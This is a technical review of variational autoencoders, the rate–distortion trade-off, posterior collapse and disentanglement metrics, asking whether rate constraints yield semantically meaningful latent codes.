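# Hierarchical Latent Variables and Whether Rate Constraints Produce Semantic Structure

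## Rate, distortion and what counts as semantic structure

A latent variable model explains each observation using quantities that are not directly observed. For a photograph of a chair, the observation x is a grid of pixels. The latent variables, or latents, form a shorter description z, called the code, from which the model can reconstruct the photograph or something close to it. Deep generative models use neural networks to map x to z and z back to x. They are usually trained on unlabelled data, so nobody specifies that chairs vary in type, colour and orientation.

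Researchers often hope that limiting the length of the code will produce such properties anyway. "Red chair, seen from the left" takes few bits and determines many pixels, so a model limited to a few bits might learn something like it. This argument leaves open how to count the bits, what the model gives up in exchange for a shorter code, and what would count as success.

### The variational autoencoder and its loss

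*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder is a network that maps an input x to a probability distribution over codes, q(z|x), usually a Gaussian with a separate mean and standard deviation for each latent. The decoder maps a code z to a distribution over data, p(x|z). The prior, p(z), is a distribution over codes that does not depend on the input, most often a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every latent. The VAE reconstructs an image by encoding it, drawing a code from q(z|x) and decoding that code. It generates a new image by decoding a code drawn from the prior.

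The randomness in a VAE's encoder makes the information in the code finite, and training can penalize that information. An ordinary autoencoder maps each image to an exact point, and an exact real number can in principle hold unlimited information. A VAE's decoder receives only a noisy sample, so it cannot reliably distinguish two images whose code distributions overlap.

Xiao and Bamler (2023), in *Trading Information Between Latents in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders*, write the training loss in a form that makes the price explicit:

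L = D + βR

D = average of −log p(x|z), over codes z drawn from q(z|x)

R = KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The distortion D is large when the decoder, given the code, assigns the original image a low probability. If the decoder outputs a Gaussian with a fixed variance σ² for each pixel, D equals the squared pixel error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Squared error is thus one choice of distortion among many, though papers often use it without comment.

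The rate R is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another and equals zero only when the two match. Here it gives the amount of information needed to send a sample from the encoder to a receiver who has only the prior, measured in bits or in nats (natural-logarithm units; one nat is about 1.44 bits). A Gaussian latent with mean μ and standard deviation s contributes ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) nats. With μ = 0 and s = 1, the latent matches the prior, so it adds nothing to the rate and carries no information. With μ = 1 and s = 0.1, it contributes 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, which is about the amount needed to identify one of ten equally likely classes.

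β sets the exchange rate between the two terms, and a larger β means a tighter bottleneck. At β = 1 the loss is that of the original VAE, and its negative is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that never exceeds the log-probability the model gives to the data. With any other β the model goes by the name β-VAE. One warning about comparing values of β across papers: with a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, only the product βσ² affects which model wins, so doubling the decoder variance has the same effect as doubling β.

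### What the bound permits

No choice of networks drives both terms to zero. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, derived the limits, with R and D averaged over the data:

H − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R, and therefore R + D ≥ H

H is the entropy of the data, the average number of nats per data point that the best possible lossless compression needs. I(X;Z) is the mutual information between input and code, or how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the input. The rate is only an upper bound on I(X;Z). *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) gives the gap between them as the KL divergence between the average code distribution over the whole dataset and the prior. When the prior fits the codes badly, the rate includes nats that carry no information about the input.

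The bound means that every detail of an image adds to either R or D. Details stored in the code add to R, and details the decoder has to predict add to D. The bound sets the smallest possible total but not how it is split between the two. At one extreme, the code carries everything (R = H, D = 0). At the other, the code is empty and the decoder models the entire data distribution without help (R = 0, D = H).

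If the networks were flexible enough to make both inequalities equalities, then D = H − I and R = I, and the loss would be H + (β − 1)I. At β = 1 the mutual information drops out, so an empty code and a full one get the same score. The best code holds all the information about the input when β is below 1 and none of it when β is above 1. A moderate rate therefore comes from the limits of actual networks, typically from a decoder too weak to model pixels without the code.

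Alemi and colleagues used a small simulated dataset to show that this matters. A hidden binary variable, with a 70/30 split, generated noisy observations that shared 0.5 nats of information with it. A model trained at β = 1 reproduced the distribution of the data, but its code carried almost no information (0.0002 nats). When they trained the same model to a target rate of 0.5 nats, it reached 0.4999 nats, and its codes formed two clusters of about 70% and 30%. The result is clear, but the researchers knew the right rate beforehand, and the data had only one hidden variable, so there was little else for the code to store.

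Their experiments on MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits, are closer to practice. One model paired a simple encoder with a powerful autoregressive decoder, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. All figures are in nats.

| β | Rate R | Distortion D | R + D | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | nearly pixel-perfect |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | digit and handwriting style preserved |
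| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | digit and stroke width preserved, details vary |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | unrelated to the input |

The lowest total for any of their models was 80.2 nats, so H is at most 80.2 nats. About half of the 156 nats in the top row is therefore overhead from a poorly fitting prior. The totals in the two bottom rows differ by only 0.3 nats, yet only one of the two models has a usable code. This jump occurs between β = 1 and β = 1.1, where the idealised formula predicts it.

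Alemi and colleagues call the β = 1 model a "semantic encoder". They based this label on looking at sample reconstructions, not on a classifier or a disentanglement score. They trained 12 architectures at β = 1 and count one semantic encoder among them in the main text, but none in the appendix.

### Empty codes and strong decoders

The model in the bottom row has posterior collapse, meaning that its encoder outputs the prior for every input, so the latents carry no information about the input. Collapse can affect a whole code or individual latents, and *λ-VAE* (2026) notes that researchers often measure it separately for each latent. A collapsed model can still generate good samples. The one on MNIST generated good digits, but it reconstructed an 8 as a 3.

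*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that collapse occurs exactly when the latent is non-identifiable, which means that the fitted model gives the data the same likelihood whatever value the latent takes. Better optimisation alone does not fix this. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that collapse sets in once the decoder variance σ² exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. For a general β, βσ² replaces σ². Above this threshold, even the most useful latent reduces distortion by less than it increases the rate. The threshold depends only on pixel variance, so it is the same whether or not the direction of greatest variance corresponds to anything a person would name.

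One remedy, free bits, sets a minimum rate for each latent. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) explains that when a latent's divergence drops below this minimum, training stops passing gradients through its rate term, so that term no longer pushes the divergence lower. This helps preserve an amount of information in each latent but does not determine which information is kept.

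Many current image generators use diffusion models, which are also strong enough to produce good images without a code. Training adds Gaussian noise of random strength to a clean image and adjusts a network to minimize the squared error in predicting that noise from the noisy image and the noise strength. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step. If the network also receives a code z, it becomes a diffusion decoder, and the code steers the denoising towards one image. Where the code leaves a detail open, the decoder supplies a plausible one. A reconstruction can therefore look sharp and still differ from the original, so sharpness is weak evidence of what the code contains.

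### A named target, or the input itself

The idea that compression extracts meaning has a respectable source, and in the source the word "meaning" has an exact sense. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, began from speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, so one can compress a recording enormously and lose none of the words. But someone has to decide that the words are what matters. Classical rate–distortion theory hides the decision in the distortion measure, and an arbitrary measure amounts, in their phrase, to "an arbitrary feature selection". They proposed to name a second variable Y, such as the transcript, and to look for the code that minimises

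I(Z;X) − βI(Z;Y)

Their β multiplies the relevant information, so a larger β loosens the bottleneck, the reverse of its role in D + βR.

In the solution, the probability of assigning input x to code z is proportional to p(z) · exp(−β · KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z) )). The KL term is the distortion, and it measures how much the distribution of Y given z differs from the distribution of Y given x. Two recordings of the word "seven" by different speakers can share a code without distortion if Y is the transcript, but merging them causes high distortion if Y is the speaker's identity. Changing Y can therefore change the code completely, even if the signal and the number of bits stay the same.

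*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) made the method practical for neural networks. Its loss has the VAE's rate term, but the decoder predicts a label instead of reconstructing the image. On MNIST, with the digit as Y and a code of 256 latents, the best setting had a test error of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The error rose sharply once the code held less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, too few to distinguish ten classes. The best codes held between 10 and 100 bits, several times what the label requires, so the tightest sufficient bottleneck was not the most accurate, even with the relevant variable given.

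A β-VAE replaces Y with X in the decoder term of the information bottleneck loss. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) shows that this is the only difference between the two losses, but it removes the variable that defined relevance. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) shows that when Y = X, the original objective reduces to (1 − β)I(Z;X), which depends only on the amount of information. Xiao and Bamler make the same point about VAEs when they describe information theory as "agnostic to the qualitative features" that each piece of information represents.

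So if a VAE code does line up with object class or pose, that preference must come from something other than the number of bits. The candidates are the distortion measure, the network architecture, the prior, the data statistics, and any labels used in training. The rate still limits how much information the code can carry about any label Y, because I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R. Xiao and Bamler use this chain to bound the accuracy of any classifier that works from the code. For example, 2 bits are too few to identify ten digits without error, while 4 bits are enough but could equally well encode slant and stroke width instead.

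### Four meanings of "semantic"

Papers in this field call a code semantic when each latent matches a single factor of variation, when a classifier can read labels from it, when its higher layers are more abstract than its lower ones, or when people can understand and edit it. A code can have one of these properties without the others, so each needs a separate test.

A match between latents and factors goes by the name disentanglement. Measuring it requires data whose factors are known exactly, which in practice mostly means synthetic data. The usual example is dSprites, a set of 64 × 64 black-and-white images that vary in shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Two of the common scores start from a table of latents against factors. Here is an invented one, with three latents and three factors:

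| | Colour | Size | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Latent C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed the mutual information gap (MIG) in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*. For this score, each entry is the mutual information between latent and factor, divided by the entropy of the factor, so 1 means the latent determines the factor completely. The MIG is the difference between the highest and second-highest entries in each column, averaged over the columns, and lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues use the gap rather than the highest entry alone because a factor should score badly if it is spread over several latents or if two latents both encode it. In the table the gaps are 1, 1 and 0, so MIG = 0.67.

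DCI-D, the disentanglement part of a framework that Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams published in 2018, looks along the rows. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out the calculation. One trains a predictor, such as a random forest, to recover each factor from all the latents, and records how much each latent contributes, scaled so that every column sums to 1. For each latent one then computes

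Dᵢ = 1 − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_K(1/pᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the share of latent i's total importance that goes to factor j, and K is the number of factors. A latent that serves one factor scores 1, and a latent that serves all of them equally scores 0. The overall score weights each latent by its share of the total importance. If the numbers in the table are importances, latent A divides its importance between two factors and scores 0.37, while B and C score 1 each. With weights of ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙, DCI-D = 0.58.

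MIG penalises the split of angle between B and C but not the mixture of colour and size in A, while DCI-D does the opposite. If A held all three factors and the other latents held nothing, MIG would be a perfect 1 and DCI-D would be 0. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that on simple data a large β gathers all the factors into one latent and MIG goes up. A tight rate limit can therefore raise MIG while making the code more entangled.

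MIG scores also depend on how they are computed. Chen and colleagues used noisy samples from the encoder, whereas *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses the encoder's means for 10,000 data points and sorts each latent into 20 bins. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both versions, and the score is lower with noisy samples. MIG values are therefore hard to compare unless the version is stated.

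Whether labels can be read from a code is a separate question, usually tested with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen code. Eastwood and colleagues give the clearest example of how this property differs from disentanglement. If the true factors are mixed linearly so that every latent contains an equal amount of each, a linear probe recovers all the factors perfectly, but the disentanglement score, DCI-D, is 0.

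A successful probe is informative only if the probe is simple, because raw pixels contain every label that a person could read from the picture, and a large enough network will extract them. Eastwood and colleagues propose plotting the prediction error against the capacity of the probe and scoring a code by how early the error falls, a property they call explicitness. The size of the code also affects the scores. On MPI3D-Real, a set of images with seven known factors, they compared plain autoencoders with 5 to 500 latents. As the codes grew, informativeness (how well the best probe does) rose from 0.75 to 1.0, and explicitness rose from 0.74 to 0.93. A loose bottleneck can therefore score better on a probe for reasons that have little to do with how the code organises its contents.

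The question of abstraction across layers applies only to hierarchical VAEs, which stack several layers of latents from z_L at the top to z_1 nearest the data. The claim is that the top layer determines what the image depicts and the lower layers add texture and detail. One can test this by running the same probe on each layer, or by holding the top layer fixed, resampling the lower ones and checking which properties of the image change.

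In the most demanding sense, latents are semantic only if people can understand and use them. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave participants one slider per latent and asked them to move the sliders until the output agreed with a target image on 90% of the active pixels. Participants could skip a question after 30 seconds. Fifteen people worked on each dataset, and each tried three models with five latents. In one model the sliders controlled the true factors, another was a VAE, and the third was a plain autoencoder with no rate penalty. The second dataset, Sinelines, consists of curves that are each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave.

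| Share of targets completed | dSprites | Sinelines |
|---|---|---|
| True factors | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| VAE | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The order agrees with MIG and DCI-D on the same models, which is some reassurance that those scores track something people can use. The gap between the true factors and the plain autoencoder is large and statistically significant, but the VAE's place between them is less certain because its differences from both were only marginally significant. Even with the true factors, people left a quarter of the dSprites targets unfinished, so the task measures how hard the controls are to use as well as how clear the code is.

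Ross and colleagues also tried an easier test, in which participants saw example images for low, medium and high values of one latent and guessed its value in a new image. This test did not reliably separate the models. On Sinelines, participants were correct 81% of the time with the plain autoencoder but only 65% with the true factors. They explained that they had matched images by eye without working out what the latent did. A second version used latent traversals, which are rows of images in which one latent varies while the rest stay fixed, and it separated the models no better. Many papers present traversals as evidence that a latent has a meaning.

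## Which information a rate limit keeps

If a VAE's encoder and decoder are both linear and the data are Gaussian, one can calculate by hand which information the bottleneck keeps. The encoder multiplies the input by a matrix and adds Gaussian noise, the decoder multiplies the code by another matrix, and the decoder variance σ² is fixed. Practical VAEs are nonlinear, but the calculation gives a rule precise enough to test on them.

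### The linear Gaussian case

Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which variations in the data are uncorrelated. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that each latent in an optimal linear VAE encodes one principal component. The calculation can therefore treat each direction separately.

Let x be the position of a data point along a direction with mean 0 and variance λ. The encoder outputs z = vx plus noise of variance s², and the decoder outputs wz. Averaged over the data, this direction contributes

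R = ½(v²λ + s² − 1 − ln s²)

D = [(1 − wv)²λ + w²s²] / 2σ² + constant

In D, the term with λ is the error from shrinking the signal, and the term with s² is encoder noise that reaches the output. Setting the derivatives of D + βR with respect to v, s² and w to zero leaves two possibilities. Either w = 0 and the latent is empty, or

w² = λ − βσ² and s² = βσ²/λ

The solution with a working latent exists only if λ > βσ², and wherever it exists it has the lower loss. At that solution v²λ + s² equals 1, so most of R cancels and the rate is

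R = ½ log₂(λ / βσ²) bits

The remaining squared error is βσ² in every direction that the code keeps, and λ in every direction that it drops.

The rule follows from comparing how much extra rate lowers D with how much it raises the rate penalty. After R nats, the squared error along a direction is λe^(−2R), so a small increase in rate lowers D by the current squared error divided by σ², per nat. It also raises the penalty by β per nat. Adding rate therefore lowers the total until the error has fallen to βσ². In a direction whose variance is below βσ², even the first fraction of a nat raises the penalty more than it lowers D.

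Suppose that X-ray images vary along only three uncorrelated directions: exposure, with variance 4; patient size, with variance 1; and a faint shadow that indicates disease, with variance 0.25. The decoder variance is 0.1. The table lists the rate of each direction in bits.

| β | Threshold βσ² | Exposure | Patient size | Shadow | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.66 | 1.66 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
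| 4 | 0.4 | 1.66 | 0.66 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 2.45 |
| 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.25 |

At β = 4 the code holds 1.66 bits about exposure and nothing about the shadow. A doctor may care only about the shadow, but a classifier that works from this code can do no better than guess whether it is there. Raising β from 1 to 4 removes up to one bit from each direction, and the shadow's direction held only 0.66 bits at β = 1. The code includes the shadow again only when β falls below 2.5, and by then it already holds 2 bits about exposure. Lowering β therefore can't add information about the shadow without also keeping a precise record of the exposure.

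Now multiply the shadow coordinate by 4 before training. Its variance rises to 4, and at β = 4 it gets 1.66 bits, as much as exposure. Weighting errors in the shadow 16 times as heavily in the distortion would have the same effect. The patients, the disease and β are all as they were. In this model the order in which directions enter the code depends on how much each one varies and on how heavily the distortion measure counts its errors. What a direction means plays no part. (Replacing a pixel decoder with a diffusion decoder is also a change of distortion measure, though a less transparent one.)

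*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) gives the same condition for each direction, and distinguishes partial collapse, in which some directions remain, from complete collapse. In the X-ray example, partial collapse begins at β = 2.5 and complete collapse at β = 40.

### Fixed and learned decoder noise

Since only the product βσ² matters, a fixed decoder variance acts as a rate limit even if nobody intended it to. Lucas and colleagues observed that many public VAE implementations leave the variance at 1. They trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST, with the variance fixed at several different values, and counted a latent as collapsed if its divergence from the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images.

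| Fixed σ² | Collapsed latents | Rate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 29 |
| 1 | 27% | 125 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 369 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 696 |

These nonlinear networks follow the pattern that the linear rule predicts. The pattern was less regular on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. About 3% of the latents collapsed at σ² = 1 and 33% at σ² = 0.1, although the rule predicts fewer at the smaller σ².

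Training can also adjust σ² together with the networks. In the linear model at β = 1, the best σ² is the average variance of the directions that have no latent in the code. With two latents for the X-rays, σ² becomes 0.25, the variance of the shadow. Exposure then gets 2 bits, patient size gets 1, and the shadow gets none, because the model treats it as noise. Here the number of latents, rather than β, excludes the shadow, but the same direction is lost in both cases.

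Learning σ² can also help training escape collapsed solutions, which are stable when a fixed σ² is too large. Lucas and colleagues showed that in the linear model, these solutions usually become saddle points when σ² is learned. The results of their nonlinear models still depended on the initial σ², which the linear theory does not predict. On MNIST, σ² ended at 1.32 with 74% of the latents collapsed when it started at 10, and at 1.21 with 27% collapsed when it started at 0.001.

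*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* adds that learning σ² cannot help when the data vary equally in every direction. The linear VAE then collapses completely, even at β = 1, because the learned noise rises to match the common variance and no direction has enough variance above it to be worth encoding.

KL annealing, a common remedy for collapse, raises β gradually from 0 to 1 during training. Lucas and colleagues found that with a fixed σ² it only delayed collapse on MNIST. Fewer latents were empty while β was small, but more emptied as β reached 1. Annealing worked better with a learned σ², because σ² could shrink while β was low and then stay small.

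### Thresholds, dataset size and training time

The formula assumes that training has found the best solution and that the data are plentiful. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023; published in a physics journal in 2025), Ichikawa and Hukushima worked out when more data recovers a direction that a small dataset leaves out. Their simulated data contain one signal direction in a high-dimensional space. The noise has variance η in every direction and the signal adds ρ, so the signal direction has variance ρ + η. They set σ² to 1.

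With unlimited data, the rate is ½ ln((ρ + η)/β) nats, which is the linear rule with λ = ρ + η. Once β reaches ρ + η, the code carries no information however many examples there are, which is called "inevitable posterior collapse". β therefore differs from weight decay, the usual penalty on large network weights, whose influence fades as the dataset grows. The derivation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but simulations in 5,000 dimensions agreed closely with its predictions.

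Below the threshold, a larger β requires more examples before the model begins to recover the signal, and the number grows without limit as β approaches the threshold. But if β is too small, the model fits the background noise. In the simulations, β = 1.5 recovered the signal best when there were between about 1 and 2.6 examples per dimension, and β = 1 was best with more. The model needed a larger dataset to come near the best possible trade-off between rate and distortion when the rate was high and the distortion low.

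With unlimited data, the best β equals η, the variance of the noise. The linear formulas show why. When β = η and σ² = 1, the squared decoder weight, λ − βσ², equals the signal strength ρ. The threshold also equals the variance of the noise directions, so the code keeps only the signal.

This result favours rate limits, but it depends on Ichikawa and Hukushima defining the signal in their data as the direction with extra variance. If the property of interest lay in one of the noise directions, like the shadow in the X-rays, this choice of β would not recover it, however much data was available.

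They also trained nonlinear VAEs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. Instead of signal recovery, they measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, a score of how realistic generated images are. The score varied with β as predicted. Collapse set in at large β, larger datasets raised the threshold, and the best β moved towards the noise strength they had estimated from the low-variance directions. The agreement is qualitative, and sample realism differs considerably from the quantity in the theory.

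Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, trained a linear VAE on a stream of fresh examples and found that when β is above the threshold, the model collapses however long it trains. Below the threshold, a larger β causes a longer plateau during which the model learns nothing useful about the signal. They also gave a model two latents for data with only one signal direction. With a small β, which loosens the bottleneck, the spare latent fitted background noise. This added information to the code but no more of the signal, and it made generalisation worse.

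Li and colleagues ran the most recent test of the collapse threshold, asking whether the largest eigenvalue also predicts complete collapse in nonlinear models. They varied σ² on Gaussian data in 8 dimensions, where the predicted threshold was 1, and on CIFAR-10 photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 grey pixels, where it was 23.78. For a convolutional VAE on Fashion-MNIST, they varied β instead, with a predicted threshold of 22.15. In all three cases, the rate fell to about zero near the predicted value. Before that point, individual latents appeared to stop carrying information at different settings, as the direction-by-direction rule would suggest, though Li and colleagues leave a theory of this to future work.

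The proof establishes less than the experiments might suggest. It assumes Gaussian data and shows only that, above the threshold, no small change to a collapsed model improves the loss. A nonlinear model could still have a better solution far from the collapsed one. For full-resolution natural images, the rule is best treated as a good first guess about which information disappears.

### The order in which a growing code takes up factors

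Directions of variance are different from factors of variation. Moving a white square across a black background changes only one factor, the square's position, but the images do not lie along a straight line in pixel space, so no single principal component captures the movement. Finding out which factors a nonlinear model encodes first therefore required an experiment.

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, replaced the fixed β with a schedule. Their loss is

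L = D + γ|R − C|

where C is a target rate, or capacity, and γ is a large constant (they used 1,000) that holds the actual rate close to the target. Over 100,000 training steps they raised C from near zero to 25 nats. They began with a simplified model that received the true factors of dSprites as input, with no encoder to learn from pixels. The model could only choose how strongly to scale each factor and how much noise to add to it, so the experiment measured which factors are worth the most to the decoder at each capacity.

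| Capacity (nats) | Properties that the reconstructions reproduce |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | position |
| 7.3 | position, size |
| 15.4 | position, size, shape |
| 23.8 | position, size, shape, rotation |

Below 5 nats, the model divided all of its capacity equally between horizontal and vertical position. It began to encode size at around 6 nats.

Burgess and colleagues explain the order in which factors enter the code by the pixel likelihood. If the reconstructed shape is even a few pixels off, many pixels are wrong and the likelihood drops sharply, so encoding position improves the likelihood most at first. Each increase in precision helps less than the last. Eventually another bit about size improves the likelihood more than another bit about position, and size enters the code. This is the same comparison as in the linear case, applied to curved factors.

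A person describing a dSprites image would probably start with its shape, such as "a heart" or "a square". The dataset has only three shapes, so an efficient code could identify the right one with 1.6 bits, or 1.1 nats. Yet at 7.3 nats the reconstructions still did not show the shape. Shape came after position because confusing a small square with a small ellipse changes few pixels.

Burgess and colleagues then applied the schedule to a full β-VAE that learned from pixels alone, on a coloured version of dSprites. Its latents, ranked by rate, controlled vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape, rotation and colour, which took three latents. Two more encoded nothing. The evidence for what each latent controlled comes from traversals, which interactive tests by Ross and colleagues found to be a weak guide to whether people understand a latent. For images of chairs, Burgess and colleagues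 wrote that it was unclear what the latents should correspond to.

Their account also explains why a low rate places similar-looking images close together in the code. A low rate forces the encoder's distributions for different images to overlap, so the decoder sometimes reconstructs the wrong image. This adds the least reconstruction error when the two images have similar pixels, so training places such images near each other. They illustrated this with images of a single blurred dot at varying positions. A VAE with β = 1 spread the dot's two coordinates over four latents, and small steps in the code sometimes made the dot jump. With β = 150, the VAE needed only two latents, and small steps moved the dot smoothly.

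Pixel similarity is again a property of the distortion measure. It reflects a moving dot's position well, since dots at nearby positions overlap, but it can be a poor guide to object class. A handwritten 3 may share more pixels with an 8 than with another 3 a few pixels to the left.

Burgess and colleagues argue that a new factor should get its own latent because the encoder's Gaussian noise is independent in each latent. Factors that differ in how much they help the decoder need different amounts of noise, and the encoder can only arrange this by placing them in different latents. This argument depends on the form of the encoder and does not follow from a limit on the total rate.

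*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* includes the capacity schedule among its standard methods under the name AnnealedVAE. *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018) used the schedule on images of two balls that moved independently, raising the capacity to 12. In most runs the model encoded the two balls separately. The paper's explanation is that the larger ball contributes more to the reconstruction error, so the model encodes its position first and the smaller ball's position when capacity allows. This explanation gives no reason for the model to separate balls of the same size, although a person could tell them apart just as easily.

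### The same loss at very different rates

With the simple decoders considered so far, every property of the image that the code omits shows up as error. A decoder that can model the dependence between pixels can capture some of those properties itself, so omitting them from the code need not add error. Alemi and colleagues used 209 training runs on MNIST, with β between 0.1 and 10, to test how close actual models come to the ideal case, in which a full code and an empty one score the same at β = 1.

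Of the 209 runs, the one with the lowest total loss had a rate of about zero. Anyone who chose among them by the ELBO, the standard measure of success, would have picked a model whose code contains almost no information about the image. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the total loss also barely distinguished codes that could hold a good description of the character from codes that held almost no information. Fourteen models had total losses between 90.4 and 91.2 nats, while their rates ranged from 0.007 to 10.9 nats.

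Adding a nat to the code improves the objective only if it lowers the distortion by more than β. After the first few rows of an image, an autoregressive decoder can often infer which digit it is drawing, so encoding the digit lowers the distortion only a little. The same information helps much more when the decoder produces all pixels independently given the code. On MNIST, the difference was visible only at low rates. Above about 22 nats, the best models with simple decoders did about as well as the best with autoregressive ones.

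A strong decoder can also usefully change what remains in the code. It can predict local texture and the course of a stroke from nearby pixels, so the code only needs to carry information that the decoder can't infer from them. The "semantic encoder" described earlier fits this pattern, though a small increase in β emptied its code.

Alemi and colleagues propose lowering β below 1 as a simple remedy for strong decoders that ignore the code, but this cannot always select a particular rate. On a plot of the best achievable distortion against the rate, each β selects the point where the curve has slope −β. If part of the curve is a straight line, every point on that part has the same loss at the matching β, so no value of β can single one out. They therefore trained their toy model to a target rate by penalising the distance between the actual rate and the target.

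### Setting the rate in bits

The target-rate loss and the capacity schedule of Burgess and colleagues are nearly the same method. Both add the absolute difference between the rate and a target value to the distortion, but the schedule changes the target during training. With either method, a designer can target a rate of 10 nats directly instead of searching for a β that produces it.

Braithwaite and Kleijn (2018), in *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders*, objected that a penalty does not guarantee that the model meets its target. They built the limit into the encoder. The designer, not training, fixes the variance of its noise, s², at the same value below 1 for every latent, and training pushes the codes of the whole dataset towards a standard Gaussian. Each latent is then a communication channel with a known ratio of signal to noise, and a code with d latents can carry at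 most

(d/2) log₂(1/s²) bits

Ten latents with s² = 0.25, for example, carry at most 10 bits. Braithwaite and Kleijn expect training to use the full capacity in most cases, since every bit that helps reconstruction raises the likelihood being maximised. That would also prevent the collapse to an empty code. They compare their method with the Mutual Autoencoder, which is trained to reach a chosen amount of mutual information, using an additional network to estimate it. The estimate is a lower bound of unknown quality, and the extra network slows training.

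Fixing the number of bits this way also changes which bits the model keeps. In the X-ray example, the β-VAE at β = 4 used 2.32 bits in total and gave none to the shadow. Three latents with equal noise use the same total when s² = 0.34. Because the codes must fill a standard Gaussian evenly, each direction, including the shadow, receives 0.77 bits. The total squared error rises from 1.05 to 1.80 because the model now records exposure and patient size less precisely than minimizing pixel error requires.

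The two codes have the same rate and come from the same data, but only one contains any information about the disease. This is because the encoder's noise is distributed differently over the latents. If there were two equally noisy latents instead of three, the best code would again consist of exposure and patient size.

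## When single latents match single factors

The best-known claim that a tighter rate limit makes a code semantic concerns disentanglement, the match between single latents and single factors of variation. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) proposed training VAEs with β above 1 to achieve this, for two reasons. A larger β limits how much information the code can hold, which should push the model towards a compact description of the data. It also pulls the codes towards a prior whose latents are independent. Higgins and colleagues hypothesised, and then tested, that if the images come from factors that vary independently, such as an object's position and size, a compact code with independent latents might give each factor its own latent.

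### The evidence for a larger β

Part of the evidence comes from latent traversals. At β = 1, a single latent changed both the width of a chair and the style of its legs, and on CelebA the angle of the head changed together with emotion and gender. With a larger β, separate latents controlled these properties. The values of β were 5 for chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for CelebA. This range reflects differences in image sizes and decoders more than differences in how tight each bottleneck was.

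Higgins and colleagues devised a score for dSprites. They fix one factor, such as size, and generate pairs of images that share it while every other factor varies at random. The encoder turns each image into a code. They average the absolute differences between the two codes over many pairs, and a linear classifier predicts the shared factor from these averages. If one latent encodes size and nothing else, its average difference is zero whenever size is the shared factor, which makes size easy to identify.

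| Code | Score |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
| DC-IGN, trained with partial supervision | 99.3% |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2% |
| First ten principal components | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN, an adversarial model that rewards informative latents | 73.5% |
| VAE, β = 1 | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1% |
| Ten independent components | 42.0% |

Changing β in the same architecture raised the score from 61.6% to 99.2%, so β clearly matters on these data. But the principal components beat the ordinary VAE by 23 points with no rate penalty. Independent component analysis, a linear method that looks for statistically independent directions, also produced ten numbers per image but did no better than raw pixels. It scored 43 points below the principal components, so the choice of directions matters even when the code length is fixed.

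Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, showed that the classifier's score can be perfect even when the latents miss one factor. If they separate all the others, the classifier can identify the missing factor by elimination, because no latent stays constant when that factor is fixed. They trained a β-VAE whose three working latents encoded horizontal position, vertical position and size, but not rotation, and it scored 100% with shape excluded from the scoring. Their replacement score fixes a factor, finds the latent that varies least relative to its usual spread, and predicts the factor from that latent's index by majority vote, so a factor that no latent encodes no longer gets credit.

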